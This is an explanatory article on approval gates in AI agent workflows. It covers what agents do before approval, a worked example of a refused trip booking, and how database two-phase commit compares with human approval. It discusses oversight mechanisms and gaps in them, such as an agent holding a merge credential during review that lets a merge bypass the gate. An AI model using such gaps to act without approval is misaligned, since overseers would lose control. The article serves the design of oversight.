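# Partial execution and commitment before the approval gate in agent workflows

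## What is an approval gate, and what can an agent do before reaching it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work through a task, for example by searching the web, editing files, booking rooms or sending messages. An approval gate is a point where the agent stops until a person approves or refuses the next step. Developers put gates before actions where a mistake could be serious, such as making a payment, deleting data or releasing new software. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let a person approve or reject individual operations while the agent is working.

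An agent has usually done a lot before it reaches a gate. It may have reserved something, written to people, queried outside services or obtained access to an account. These are preparatory steps, meaning anything the agent does before the gate to plan, check or prepare for the action that needs approval. Many of them have an effect, which is a lasting difference outside the model's own reasoning, including changes in what other people know and what the agent can do. A refusal at the gate does not automatically reverse these steps or their effects.

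### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software around it, which developers often call a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions in a text called the prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

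Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model requests the test command, which returns three failures, and then requests the contents of two files. After reading them, it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. It writes its closing message only after these steps.

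The model in this example can affect the computer only through software that can run, hold or reject each call, and a developer can install a gate there. But the loop itself doesn't distinguish between preparing and acting. It handles the edit the same way as the file reads, and the edit changes the user's disk before the agent has reported anything. Bolin remarks that a programming agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine, and that the final message serves as a kind of notice that the work is over.

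### Three kinds of gate

The idea of requiring approval predates most current agent products. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. One remedy the paper proposes is to prevent the agent from acting without explicit approval. Approval gates have since taken several forms, in which a person judges a single tool call, a whole plan or a finished result.

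Single-call gates are the most common kind in the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval by default before it runs a shell command, and ChatGPT requires it before calling an outside service through its Actions feature. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains the mechanism to developers who build their own agents, using the example of cancelling a customer's order. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. The model can still conclude that the order should be cancelled and request the cancellation, but the run then records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The developer's application receives the pending request and a saved state of the run, obtains a decision and resumes from that state.

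Each tool is marked separately as needing approval, and the requirement can apply to only some of a tool's calls. In a sample program in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a weather lookup needs approval only if the city is San Francisco. A tool without such a mark runs without approval. A refusal does not necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

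At a plan gate, a person approves a whole plan at once instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a Plan Mode in Claude Code in which the agent shows its intended course of action and the user reviews, edits and approves it before anything happens. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that designs series of measurements and runs them on an instrument. The agent first presents a card with the samples it may use, the objective, a budget of injections and the measurement method. It cannot submit anything to the instrument until a person clicks "Approve". It then works through the series without asking again, while software checks each submission against the approved limits. If the person denies the request, the plan remains a draft and the instrument's queue stays empty.

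A result gate comes at the end of the work. The main example in *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that proposes a pull request, a bundle of changes offered for inclusion in a shared body of code. A reviewer inspects the changed lines and the test results and then approves the merge. A translator who publishes a machine-translated article follows the same pattern. The gate sits directly before the irreversible action, so the agent can do all the reading, drafting and testing before reaching it. The agent may already hold the credential for the merge during the review, in which case, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the merge can go ahead without approval.

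Products can combine these forms. Devin, another programming agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the pull request, according to Wang and colleagues. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build the software around models, frames the design question as where to place the gates and how much autonomy to grant between them. In a looser arrangement, which the review also lists as common, the agent acts first and a person inspects the outcome before the agent commits it or continues.

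For single calls, developers place the gate by sorting the calls that need approval from those that don't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks calls covered by a deny rule, then passes those covered by an allow rule, and sends only the rest to a person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system whose developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. The system requests approval to upload a file, which is labeled always irreversible, but not to scroll a page, which is labeled never irreversible. Clicking a button could be either, so a second language model determines whether the click needs approval.

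Some guidance is permissive about what an agent can do before approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents read and search freely but wait for approval before deleting, paying or publishing. It treats email as an intermediate case, in which the agent sends the message and then notifies the user, who can undo it. This lets an agent write to third parties on a user's behalf before the user has agreed, and the user probably cannot undo an email that someone has already read.

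### A refused trip

Suppose a person asks an agent to arrange a group trip, and the agent plans one that costs 2,400 euros. The developer has placed a single approval gate in the workflow, just before the purchase. Every other step runs without approval, including storing an access token, a string of characters that lets software use the travel account without asking for the password each time.

| Time | What happens | How things stand at 11:00 |
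|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent looks up fares | The travel sites have answered its queries |
| 09:05 | It takes a free 24-hour hold on the flights | The hold is still running |
| 09:10 | It reserves a hotel that charges 60 euros for cancelling | The reservation stands |
| 09:15 | It messages the guests with proposed dates | The guests have the messages |
| 09:20 | It stores an access token for the travel account | The token is in storage |
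| 09:25 | Approval gate: the agent asks whether to buy the trip | The request has waited 95 minutes |
| 11:00 | The person refuses | |
| Only after approval | The agent buys the trip for 2,400 euros | This never happens |

The gate in this timeline works as its developer intended. The purchase does not go through, and the agent does not evade or overrule anyone. But the refusal leaves the five steps above the gate unchanged, because a gate can stop only the steps that somebody has placed behind it. Only some of those five steps commit anyone to anything.

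Moving the gate earlier lets a refusal prevent more. If the developer had also required approval for hotel reservations, the agent would have asked at 09:10. A refusal then would have avoided the cancellation fee, but the flight hold would already have been in place. A plan gate at 09:00 would have covered all five steps. The laboratory's gate is in the same position, so the agent cannot add anything to the instrument's queue before approval, and a denial leaves nothing there to remove.

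A step is behind a gate if the software will not run it without an approval decision, regardless of when the step comes in the workflow. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business software in which the agent receives an identifier for a call awaiting approval and can work on other tasks in the meantime, so that one risky operation does not hold up the whole session. An agent built this way could ask a restaurant about a table for the group at 10:00, with the request for approval still unanswered.

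### Why agents act before they ask

Developers rarely require an agent to ask before every action. Such a rule would be simple, but they have mostly good reasons for not using it.

An approver needs a specific proposal, and "a group trip in spring, price unknown" is too vague to accept or refuse sensibly. In Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, an agent that helps to plan a wedding might research venues and compare prices and availability on its own before it draws up a budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to show at the gate what the action is, why the agent proposes it, what will change and how to undo it. The agent can supply little of this without doing some research first. The laboratory software likewise checks the measurement method before the approval card appears, so a method that cannot work never reaches the queue.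 In the flight example, the agent also places a hold, which keeps the offer open for a day. Without the hold, the fare may be gone by the time the person reads the request.

Later steps also depend on the results of earlier ones. The agent cannot choose hotel nights until it knows which flights exist, and it cannot propose dates to the guests until it has both. Sometimes the agent discovers partway through that it needs another step. Anthropic gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent doesn't know what the cap is, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. A plan written beforehand would probably not have included that step. Wang and colleagues argue that a user cannot specify in advance every permission an agent will need, because new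 sub-goals emerge during the work and outside conditions change.

Approval gates also cause delays and interruptions. According to Wang and colleagues, a request such as "refactor the authentication module" can set off dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code, and each one interrupts a person who has other work to do. Anthropic writes that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, which may make their approval less meaningful. Its constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults of an overcautious assistant. OpenAI describes a similar trade-off for automatic checks of a user's request. A developer can have the check finish before the agent starts, or run it alongside the agent if speed matters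 more than avoiding "speculative work". With the second setting, the agent may already be working on a request when the check blocks it.

These reasons justify some kinds of early work more than others. The approver needed the fares and arguably the flight hold. It is less clear that the decision required a hotel reservation with a fee, and the access token was useful only if the approver said yes. Anthropic's constitution also offers a reason against early work. It asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because incomplete actions can sometimes cause more harm than either finishing or never starting. The passage is about the model's own doubts, but a person who refuses at 11:00 similarly leaves the task half done.

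*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the word "gate" in a workflow diagram implies causal control, when in execution the approval step may only record a click. The gate in the trip example did have control, because the purchase could not run without the person's consent. The refusal therefore stopped the purchase, but the agent had been working since nine o'clock and had already contacted a hotel, an airline and a group of guests.

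## When does preparing an action already commit someone to it?

Comparing two cases shows whether a preparatory step in the refused trip committed anyone. In the first, the agent took the step, the person refused, and the agent undid what it could. In the second, the agent never took the step. If the outcomes are the same, the step committed nobody. Any difference affects someone, though not necessarily the person who refused.

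The user pays the 60-euro difference on the hotel reservation. The flight hold costs the user nothing, but the airline could not sell those seats until the hold ended, so the airline or another traveller may have lost something. The guests know about the plan, and one of them may already have asked for the days off work.

Whether a step has been undone depends on how things would be without it, which is not always how they were just before it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) demonstrated this in *Can You Undo It?* with four text files. They edited each file as an agent would, simulated a colleague's later change to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved at the start. This returned all four files exactly to their original state but erased the colleague's change, which would have remained if the agent had never touched the files. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only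 the agent's edit, kept the colleague's change. Where the agent and colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

### Five properties

Words such as "irreversible" and "committed" can refer to at least five properties of an effect, which do not always occur together. An effect is durable if it outlasts the run that produced it, visible if somebody besides the user has learned of it, and hard to reverse if undoing it takes money, time or effort. It may also create an obligation or remove an option. A private note on the user's disk is durable but has none of the other four properties. Deleting the only copy of a photograph removes an option, although no outsider sees it and it creates no obligation.

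A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then a signature, a handshake or even a nod makes the deal binding. On this account, an agent that asks for a price is still negotiating, but accepting the price commits it to the deal.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines how an agent's actions can remove options for users who change their minds while it is working. It shows that once the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with a user's new wishes, those wishes cannot be fully satisfied. This follows directly from the paper's definition of "irreversible", so it is not a deep result, but it does show that a better model or planner cannot remove the limit, because the limit comes from actions already taken. The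 paper proposes tools with a built-in way to reverse their actions and workflows that leave irreversible steps until later.

Three of the steps in the trip example compare as follows.

| Property | Flight hold | Hotel reservation | Message to the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | For 24 hours | Until someone cancels it | Yes |
| Visible to others | To the airline | To the hotel | To the guests |
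| Costly to reverse | No | 60 euros | A correction is cheap, but the guests have still read the message |
| Creates an obligation | The airline must keep the seats | The user owes the price of the stay or the fee | No, though the guests may expect a trip |
| Removes an option | Other travellers cannot book the seats | Other travellers cannot book the room | Not directly |

A saved copy of the earlier state solves only part of this problem. Waghmare and Sufi say that a state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The flight hold does not meet the last condition, because the airline received it.

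### Two definitions of commit

The commit point of an effect is the moment after which software can no longer withdraw it automatically and without trace. Two recent research systems for controlling what agents do through their tools define "commit" differently, and the flight hold counts as committed under one definition but not the other.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect as committed when it becomes durable or externally visible and the software cannot automatically roll it back. A local change is committed when the software moves it from a private working area into the user's real files, and an external effect is committed when the software sends it to a service, a person or a network address.

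*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses "commit" to mean "settle finally". Its main example is a travel agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go out immediately and the providers return real confirmations, but the software holds back the email. If a step fails, the software cancels the reservations and discards the email. Each cancellation is a compensation, a new action that counteracts an earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened. The reservations count as committed only when the software settles the whole group of steps.

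In the refused trip, the flight hold committed at 09:05 under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the request had gone to the airline. Under Mohammadi and colleagues' definition, it was still uncommitted at 11:00, and the software would have released it after a refusal. The airline's position is the same under both definitions. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a provider sees a reversible effect before the commit and that cancelling it later does not change this. They accept this in order to work with airlines and hotels that have not adapted their own systems.

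For a person deciding at a gate, Chen and colleagues' definition is the better guide to what has already happened, because under the other definition "uncommitted" can include a hotel reservation with a 60-euro cancellation fee. However, it treats a free hold and a bank transfer alike, as committed on dispatch, although only the transfer costs the user money. Mohammadi and colleagues record more about what happens after a workflow is cancelled. They call an effect's outcome clean if the compensation succeeds, and unresolved if, for example, a fee remains. That fee is part of the residue, which is whatever is left of the preparatory steps after a refusal and every available attempt to undo them. A released flight hold would count as clean, even if the airline had turned away a buyer during the hold.

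The difference matters because much of an agent's preparatory work takes place in other people's systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that effects such as payments and messages often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works in its survey of agents that keep information between sessions, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

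### Classes of effect

Mohammadi and colleagues classify effects by whether a later action can undo them and whether the software can delay them. A developer assigns each tool its class in advance.

| Class | Examples | When the effect happens | If the workflow is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | File edits, database writes | As soon as the agent requests it | The software compensates for it |
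| Reversible at a cost | Refundable purchases, a hotel reservation with a fee | As soon as the agent requests it | The software compensates for it, but the cost remains |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | At the commit | The software discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | At the commit | The software never releases it |

A file write belongs to the first or the third class, depending on whether the software can hold it back. While the software is holding it back, the write is a staged effect, meaning the software has recorded it but not released it.

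Gray's older scheme is stricter about what counts as undoing. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database operation, if the transaction fails. Nobody can undo a real action, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps. Unprotected actions, such as operations on temporary files, need no undoing. In this model, the effects of a failed transaction are never visible to other transactions. A flight hold does not meet that standard, because the airline's system has already recorded it and taken the seats off sale. Releasing the hold is closer to what Gray called a compensating transaction, such as a second payment to someone who was underpaid. On this reading, the airline committed the hold at 09:05, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

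Published schemes also disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues class it as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) does too, because it counts an effect as irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state alone. Taken strictly, that criterion would make the flight hold irreversible as well, because releasing it requires the airline's cooperation. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes (no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible) and class a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. The counterfactual test supports that classification, because guests who receive a correction still know what the first message told them.

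An effect can also change class while the approver is deciding. *POLAR* (2026), which scores how reversible an agent's actions are, has a category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. Once the condition lapses, the score drops to zero. If the hotel in the trip example had allowed free cancellation until 10:00, the reservation could have been cancelled for free when the agent asked for approval at 09:25, but not when the approver refused at 11:00.

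Tool labels often lack such detail. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi mapped these hints to their five classes, no combination corresponded to "compensable", so a step that is reversible for a fee looks either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Careful reading does not settle every label either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft listed as restorable, but after the review only two tools in the sample had that rating. Sufi, a co-author, approved mostly AI-proposed ratings in batches, so the results are weak evidence of how often independent reviewers would disagree. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences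 partly to assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change. That uncertainty also makes several everyday cases hard to classify.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent saves a draft contract in a shared folder, where everyone with access can read it, before asking whether to send it. If the request is refused and the agent deletes the draft before anyone opens it, almost nothing has changed. If a colleague has started working on the draft, deleting it destroys that work. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same situation in a small database. A tool created a table, a later user added a row, and the undo command deleted both, leaving the database looking exactly as it had at the start. When a safeguard checked for later changes first, it blocked the deletion and preserved the row. A similar check on the folder could detect a colleague's edits but might not detect that someone had read the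 draft.

A calendar invitation both records an event and sends a message to its guests. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, but when a change merely triggers a notification, they class it by how reversible the change itself is. An invitation could fall under either rule, depending on whether its purpose is to reserve the time or to tell the guests. Waghmare and Sufi concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance. The counterfactual test is easier to apply here. Deleting an event restores the user's calendar, but any guests already invited still know the proposed date, and one may have turned down another engagement.

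With a rented cloud server, the user's bill grows while the approval request waits. The agent starts the server to test some software and can stop it with one command, but the provider charges by the hour. At an assumed price of 2 euros an hour, a server that the agent starts on Friday at 17:00 will have cost 128 euros by the time the person refuses the request on Monday at 09:00. Waghmare and Sufi require a compensable action to have a bounded and knowable cost, and the server's cost is bounded only if someone has set a limit, such as an automatic shutdown. Zhai and colleagues leave elapsed time out of their model because nobody can recover it. That is reasonable for working out how far back an agent should go when its instructions change, but elapsed time still affects how much the user has to pay.

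Suppose the agent emails a furniture maker to ask whether it could deliver 200 chairs in May. In Gray's terms this is still negotiation, as long as the wording does not amount to an order. The supplier may nevertheless spend an hour on a quotation or set stock aside. It also learns something about the customer's plans, as the recipient of a lookup can. Mohammadi and colleagues' software would treat the email as irreversible and hold it until the commit, so the answer would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. A developer who wants the approver to see a real price has to let the question go out before approval, and could reasonably place the gate before the agent accepts an offer.

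A web page can send out what someone types into a form before anyone submits it. *Leaky Forms*, by Senol, Acar and colleagues, describes third-party scripts that can collect an email address even if the visitor leaves without submitting. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of about 15,000 websites. On 38.52 percent of them, third parties had installed code that could intercept keystrokes, and at least 3.18 percent sent the intercepted text to a third party's server. The study also found evidence that companies used email addresses from unsubmitted forms for marketing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists clearing a draft text field among the actions that one can undo "without residual impact". That is probably true on most sites, but the user cannot tell from looking at a form whether it is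 one of the exceptions.

The agent can also do damage by closing a tab, which may delete the only copy of something the user typed there. Whether the text can be recovered depends on the browser and the page. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

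### Drawing the line by example

*Magentic-UI* relies more on examples than on a definition of commitment. When the developers' labels leave open whether an action is reversible, the second language model answers four groups of questions about the user's safety and security; how hard the action is to undo; its effect on privacy, data and the system; and its effect on other people. If any answer is yes, the user must approve the action. In the instructions' examples, clicks that submit a form, send an email or make a purchase need approval, and so does typing potentially sensitive information. Clicking to select part of the page or entering an ordinary search query does not. When in doubt, the model should require approval.

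This rule handles several of the hard cases well. It covers sensitive text as soon as it is typed, before anyone submits it, and it would stop the agent before it emails an invitation or sends a supplier a question. It would probably also have stopped the trip agent at 09:05, since placing a hold usually means submitting a form. The person would then have had to decide about the hold before knowing what the hotel would cost.

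The examples are less helpful for the draft in the shared folder, because one requires approval for code that creates files the user has not approved, while another exempts "creating or opening files". The model has to decide which example fits, and the instruction for cases of doubt favours asking for approval.

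## What does two-phase commit guarantee, and can an approval gate guarantee the same?

By 09:25 the trip agent had arrangements with an airline and a hotel, but nobody had yet approved or refused the trip. Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when a single change began to involve several computers. Their standard solution is two-phase commit, a protocol in which every participant first promises that it can carry out the change, and then either all of them carry it out or all of them drop it. If an approval gate worked this way, approval would book the whole trip and refusal would leave no reservations. This would require support from the outside services, which most of them don't offer.

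### Atomicity and isolation

Atomicity is the all-or-nothing property of a database transaction. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) defines it to mean that a transaction either runs to completion or appears never to have run. The word "appears" matters because no computer can change two databases in the same instant. It changes one and then the other, and atomicity requires that an interruption between the two never leaves only one of them permanently changed.

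Isolation means that no transaction can read another's unfinished changes, and that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. Databases often achieve this with locks. While one transaction holds the lock on a record, any other transaction must wait to change it.

Suppose a bank moves 100 euros from an account in its Lisbon database to one in its Oslo database. Atomicity rules out a debit in Lisbon without a credit in Oslo. Isolation rules out an audit that adds up the two balances partway through the transfer and finds 100 euros missing.

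### The protocol, message by message

Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) contains one of the earliest descriptions of two-phase commit, and Skeen also credits an earlier paper by Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis. In the protocol, one computer acts as the coordinator and the others are participants. The participants in the bank's transfer are the two databases. When the protocol begins, they have already worked out their changes and locked the two accounts.

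1. The coordinator sends each database a prepare request, which asks whether it can commit.
2. Each database checks that it can make its change. If it can, it writes the change to a log on disk, with a note that it is prepared, so that the promise survives a power cut. It keeps its locks.
3. Each database votes. A yes puts it in the prepared state, where it waits for the decision. A database that votes no drops its change immediately.
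4. The coordinator decides. If every vote is yes, it writes "commit" in its own log, and from that moment the transaction will go through. If any vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it decides to abort.
5. The coordinator sends out the decision. Each database carries out or drops its change, releases its locks and returns an acknowledgement.
6. The coordinator repeats the message to any database that has not acknowledged it. Once both have, it can discard its record of the transaction.

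A database can abort on its own until it votes yes. After that it can't, because others may already have acted on its vote. *Distributed Computing From First Principles*, a 2025 textbook treatment, calls the vote "binding and immutable". Suppose both databases vote yes, the coordinator decides to commit, and Oslo credits the 100 euros. If Lisbon then aborted because its commit message was late, the customer would have the same 100 euros in both Oslo and Lisbon.

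Two-phase commit therefore guarantees that all participants reach the same outcome. It doesn't guarantee when they will reach it.

### When the coordinator stops responding

Skeen illustrates the problem with three sites, the first of which is the coordinator. The third site votes yes, and then the other two crash before it receives the decision. One of them may have aborted the transaction, or all three may have voted yes and the second site may have received the coordinator's commit message and committed just before it crashed. The third site cannot determine which happened, so it has to wait until one of the others recovers. Until then it keeps its locks, and no other transaction can change the locked records.

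This is the blocking problem, and Skeen worked out exactly which protocols avoid it. The test considers, for each state a site can be in, which states other sites could be in at the same moment. A protocol avoids blocking only if no state is compatible with both a commit and an abort elsewhere, and no site can commit while another still doesn't know that all the votes were yes. The prepared state in two-phase commit violates both conditions.

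Skeen's remedy adds a third phase. After collecting the votes, the coordinator tells every site to get ready to commit, and it sends the commit only after they acknowledge. If the coordinator crashes, a surviving site takes over, committing if it has received the "get ready" message and aborting if it is still waiting after its vote. This requires another round of messages, and the proof assumes that the network never fails and can reliably report which sites have crashed. Neither assumption is safe on the internet, where a slow service can look the same as a crashed one.

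*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a later solution, Paxos Commit, which uses 2F+1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F+1 of them do. With three coordinators, it can survive the loss of one.

Neither remedy helps when a person hasn't answered, because a spare computer can't make the decision for them. But an unanswered request is less dangerous than a crashed coordinator. A coordinator that hasn't decided can still abort safely, so approval software can set a deadline and treat silence as refusal. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that supervises agents, does this when the developer sets a time limit. Participants that have voted yes can't safely abort on their own, because they have no way to determine whether a decision exists.

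### The same protocol with a person deciding

In an approval version of two-phase commit, the person would decide, and the agent's software would record the decision and pass it to the outside services, which would be the participants.

| Two-phase commit | An ideal approval of the trip |
|---|---|
| Prepare request | The agent asks the airline and the hotel to hold what it has chosen |
| Yes vote | Each promises to complete the booking at the quoted price if told to |
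| Decision | The person approves or refuses, and the software records the answer |
| Commit or abort message | The software confirms every hold or releases every hold |
| Acknowledgement | Each company reports that it has done so |

An ordinary coordinator commits whenever all the votes are yes, but the person can refuse a trip that every company is ready to provide. Such a refusal doesn't threaten atomicity, because any participant in two-phase commit can also stop the transaction before the decision.

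This arrangement has a precedent outside AI. *The Atomic Web Browser*, by Pautasso and Babazadeh, describes a browser in which a person makes a reservation on each of several websites. When the person indicates that everything is in place, the browser confirms all the reservations together. The design assumes that every site lets a visitor reserve first and confirm or cancel later.

Recent agent systems use the vocabulary of transactions but guarantee less. Cordon, Chen and colleagues' system, has phases called prepare, validate and commit. In the prepare phase, it makes local changes in a private working copy and queues outgoing messages, but no airline or hotel promises anything. After a crash, Cordon can automatically abort a prepared transaction if there is no record that anything ran. A database that had voted yes could never do that, so "prepared" means something weaker here. Bindschaedler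 and colleagues state that their approval transactions provide neither atomic rollback nor isolation for whatever the agent's tools have changed. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a "semantic atomicity" under which a failed task has its recoverable effects rolled back or compensated, but this excludes the unrecoverable effects, which would worry an approver most.

### Most services cannot make the promise

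An email server can accept or reject a message, but it has no command for guaranteeing that it will deliver the message later if asked. Mohammadi and colleagues say that arbitrary web services and ordinary file operations also lack such a command, and they conclude that software above the tools cannot make up for its absence.

Researchers reached a similar conclusion much earlier, when companies tried to join independently run databases into one system. *On the impossibility of atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* (1991) showed that atomic commitment is impossible in general if each database keeps its autonomy, even when nothing ever fails. It becomes possible if every database holds its locks until a transaction ends, but not if even one failure can occur.

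Autonomy here means that a database runs its own transactions without outside control. Bukhres, Elmagarmid and colleagues (1993) point out in *Global Committability in Multidatabase Systems* that some databases offer no prepared state to outsiders, and that requiring one may infringe their autonomy. A database in the prepared state has given an outsider control over its locks. An airline has even less reason than a company department to let someone else's software keep seats off sale indefinitely.

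The impossibility holds in general, but not for every kind of transaction. In *Atomic commitment in multidatabase systems*, Mullen found that it is necessary to restrict the permitted transactions or give up some autonomy. He proposed a protocol called reservation commitment, which leaves the local databases unmodified. Prepare steps in everyday commerce also take the form of reservations.

### Card payments and reservations

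Many card payments have two stages. At authorisation, the merchant asks the cardholder's bank to approve an amount, and the bank sets that amount aside. At capture, the merchant collects the money. A hotel may authorise a deposit at check-in and capture only the cost of the minibar at check-out, or release the whole amount. If the merchant neither captures nor releases the amount, the authorisation lapses after a period that depends on the card network and the type of business.

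An agent could use this to prepare the payment for the trip, if the seller supports it. But an authorisation prepares only the money, so the airline would also have to hold the seats.

Try-Confirm/Cancel applies the same idea to services in general. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, explain it with a journey on two airlines, where a traveller who gets only the first flight ends up in the wrong city. In the "try" step, the software asks each airline for a reservation, and the airline returns a web address and an expiry time for it. If both reservations succeed, the software sends a confirmation to each address. If the second flight is full, it cancels the first reservation. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* documents a commercial version in which the services keep the resources reserved until the software confirms or cancels.

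The confirmation is idempotent, meaning sending it several times has the same result as sending it once. If the airline's reply gets lost, the software can resend the confirmation without buying a second seat.

The main difference from two-phase commit is the expiry time. A database that has voted yes must wait for the decision however long it takes, whereas an airline that has heard nothing by the deadline cancels the reservation itself. Pardon and Pautasso treat explicit cancellation as an optional step that frees the seat sooner, and a service doesn't have to support it. Expiry suits an approval gate well because every reservation eventually lapses without further action if the person refuses, forgets the request or loses their laptop.

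It also means the promise expires. Pardon and Pautasso acknowledge that late confirmations can break atomicity, and they don't try to provide isolation.

A prepare interface still leaves other sources of failure. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents 30 simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30 percent chance of failing. Their own system finished 57 percent of the tasks cleanly, while Try-Confirm/Cancel and several other mechanisms finished between 0 and 7 percent. They chose the failure rate as a stress test and built simplified versions of the competing mechanisms themselves, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

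### Holding resources is itself an effect

Preparing always ties up some resource. In the bank's transfer, it ties up two account records, which delays other transactions only briefly. A flight hold takes seats off sale, so it can't provide isolation even if the airline later releases it. A 2,400-euro authorisation on a card with 3,000 euros of available credit leaves the cardholder with 600 euros of credit, whether or not the trip takes place.

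So a prepare step protects the approver but burdens others, and sometimes the approver too. *Right to History* includes this burden in its accounting. When an action has to wait for a person, the software reserves the action's cost from the agent's budget. If the person refuses, the software keeps 20 percent of the reserve, rounded up, and returns the rest. An action with 12 units reserved therefore uses 3 units even if it never runs. This charge might lead a developer to ask the person first and reserve afterwards.

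### A flight hold that expires first

Two-phase commit works well in databases partly because the prepared state is usually short. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a lock that covered an agent's whole workflow and counted the average wait of 112 milliseconds as a disadvantage. The approval request in the trip example waited 95 minutes, about 50,000 times as long. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon's rollback takes a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but their timings exclude the wait for approval. Excluding it makes sense for measuring software, but the length of that wait determines whether a hold lasts until approval.

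Suppose now that the approver is travelling. The agent placed the 24-hour flight hold at 09:05 on Monday, but the approver doesn't approve the trip until 15:05 on Tuesday, six hours after the hold expired. By then the airline has put the seats back on sale and someone else has bought them, but the hotel reservation is still in force.

The person approved the trip but gets a hotel without a flight. The software can look for other seats, but if the trip now costs 2,700 euros, the approval for 2,400 doesn't cover it. Otherwise someone has to cancel the hotel and pay the 60 euros. In Pardon and Pautasso's design, the airline would answer the late confirmation with "not found". The coordinator would then report a conflict and could list the reservations it had confirmed, and a person would have to resolve the rest. If the hotel reservation had also expired, the person would have neither booking,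 and the result would still be atomic.

Computer scientists call a booking confirmation with an expiry time a lease, meaning a right that holds until a stated moment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes formal rules for what can be claimed from an agent's records. Under these rules, the confirmation shows that the reservation is held until the expiry, provided that the hotel and its booking service honor it. Afterwards, it shows only that somebody once confirmed the reservation. An approval screen that still reads "seats held" on Tuesday afternoon, after the expiry, is therefore wrong, although it was right when the agent wrote it.

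The simplest precaution is to make the approval request expire before the shortest hold does. With a deadline of 08:55 on Tuesday, the software would have released the flights and cancelled the hotel, and the person would have found an expired request and could have started again. Pardon and Pautasso let their coordinator give up when a reservation is close to expiring, and mention that a service might extend the time for a fee. Under two-phase commit, the airline would have had to keep the seats until the person answered, which took 30 hours but could have taken a month.

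### Steps added after the request

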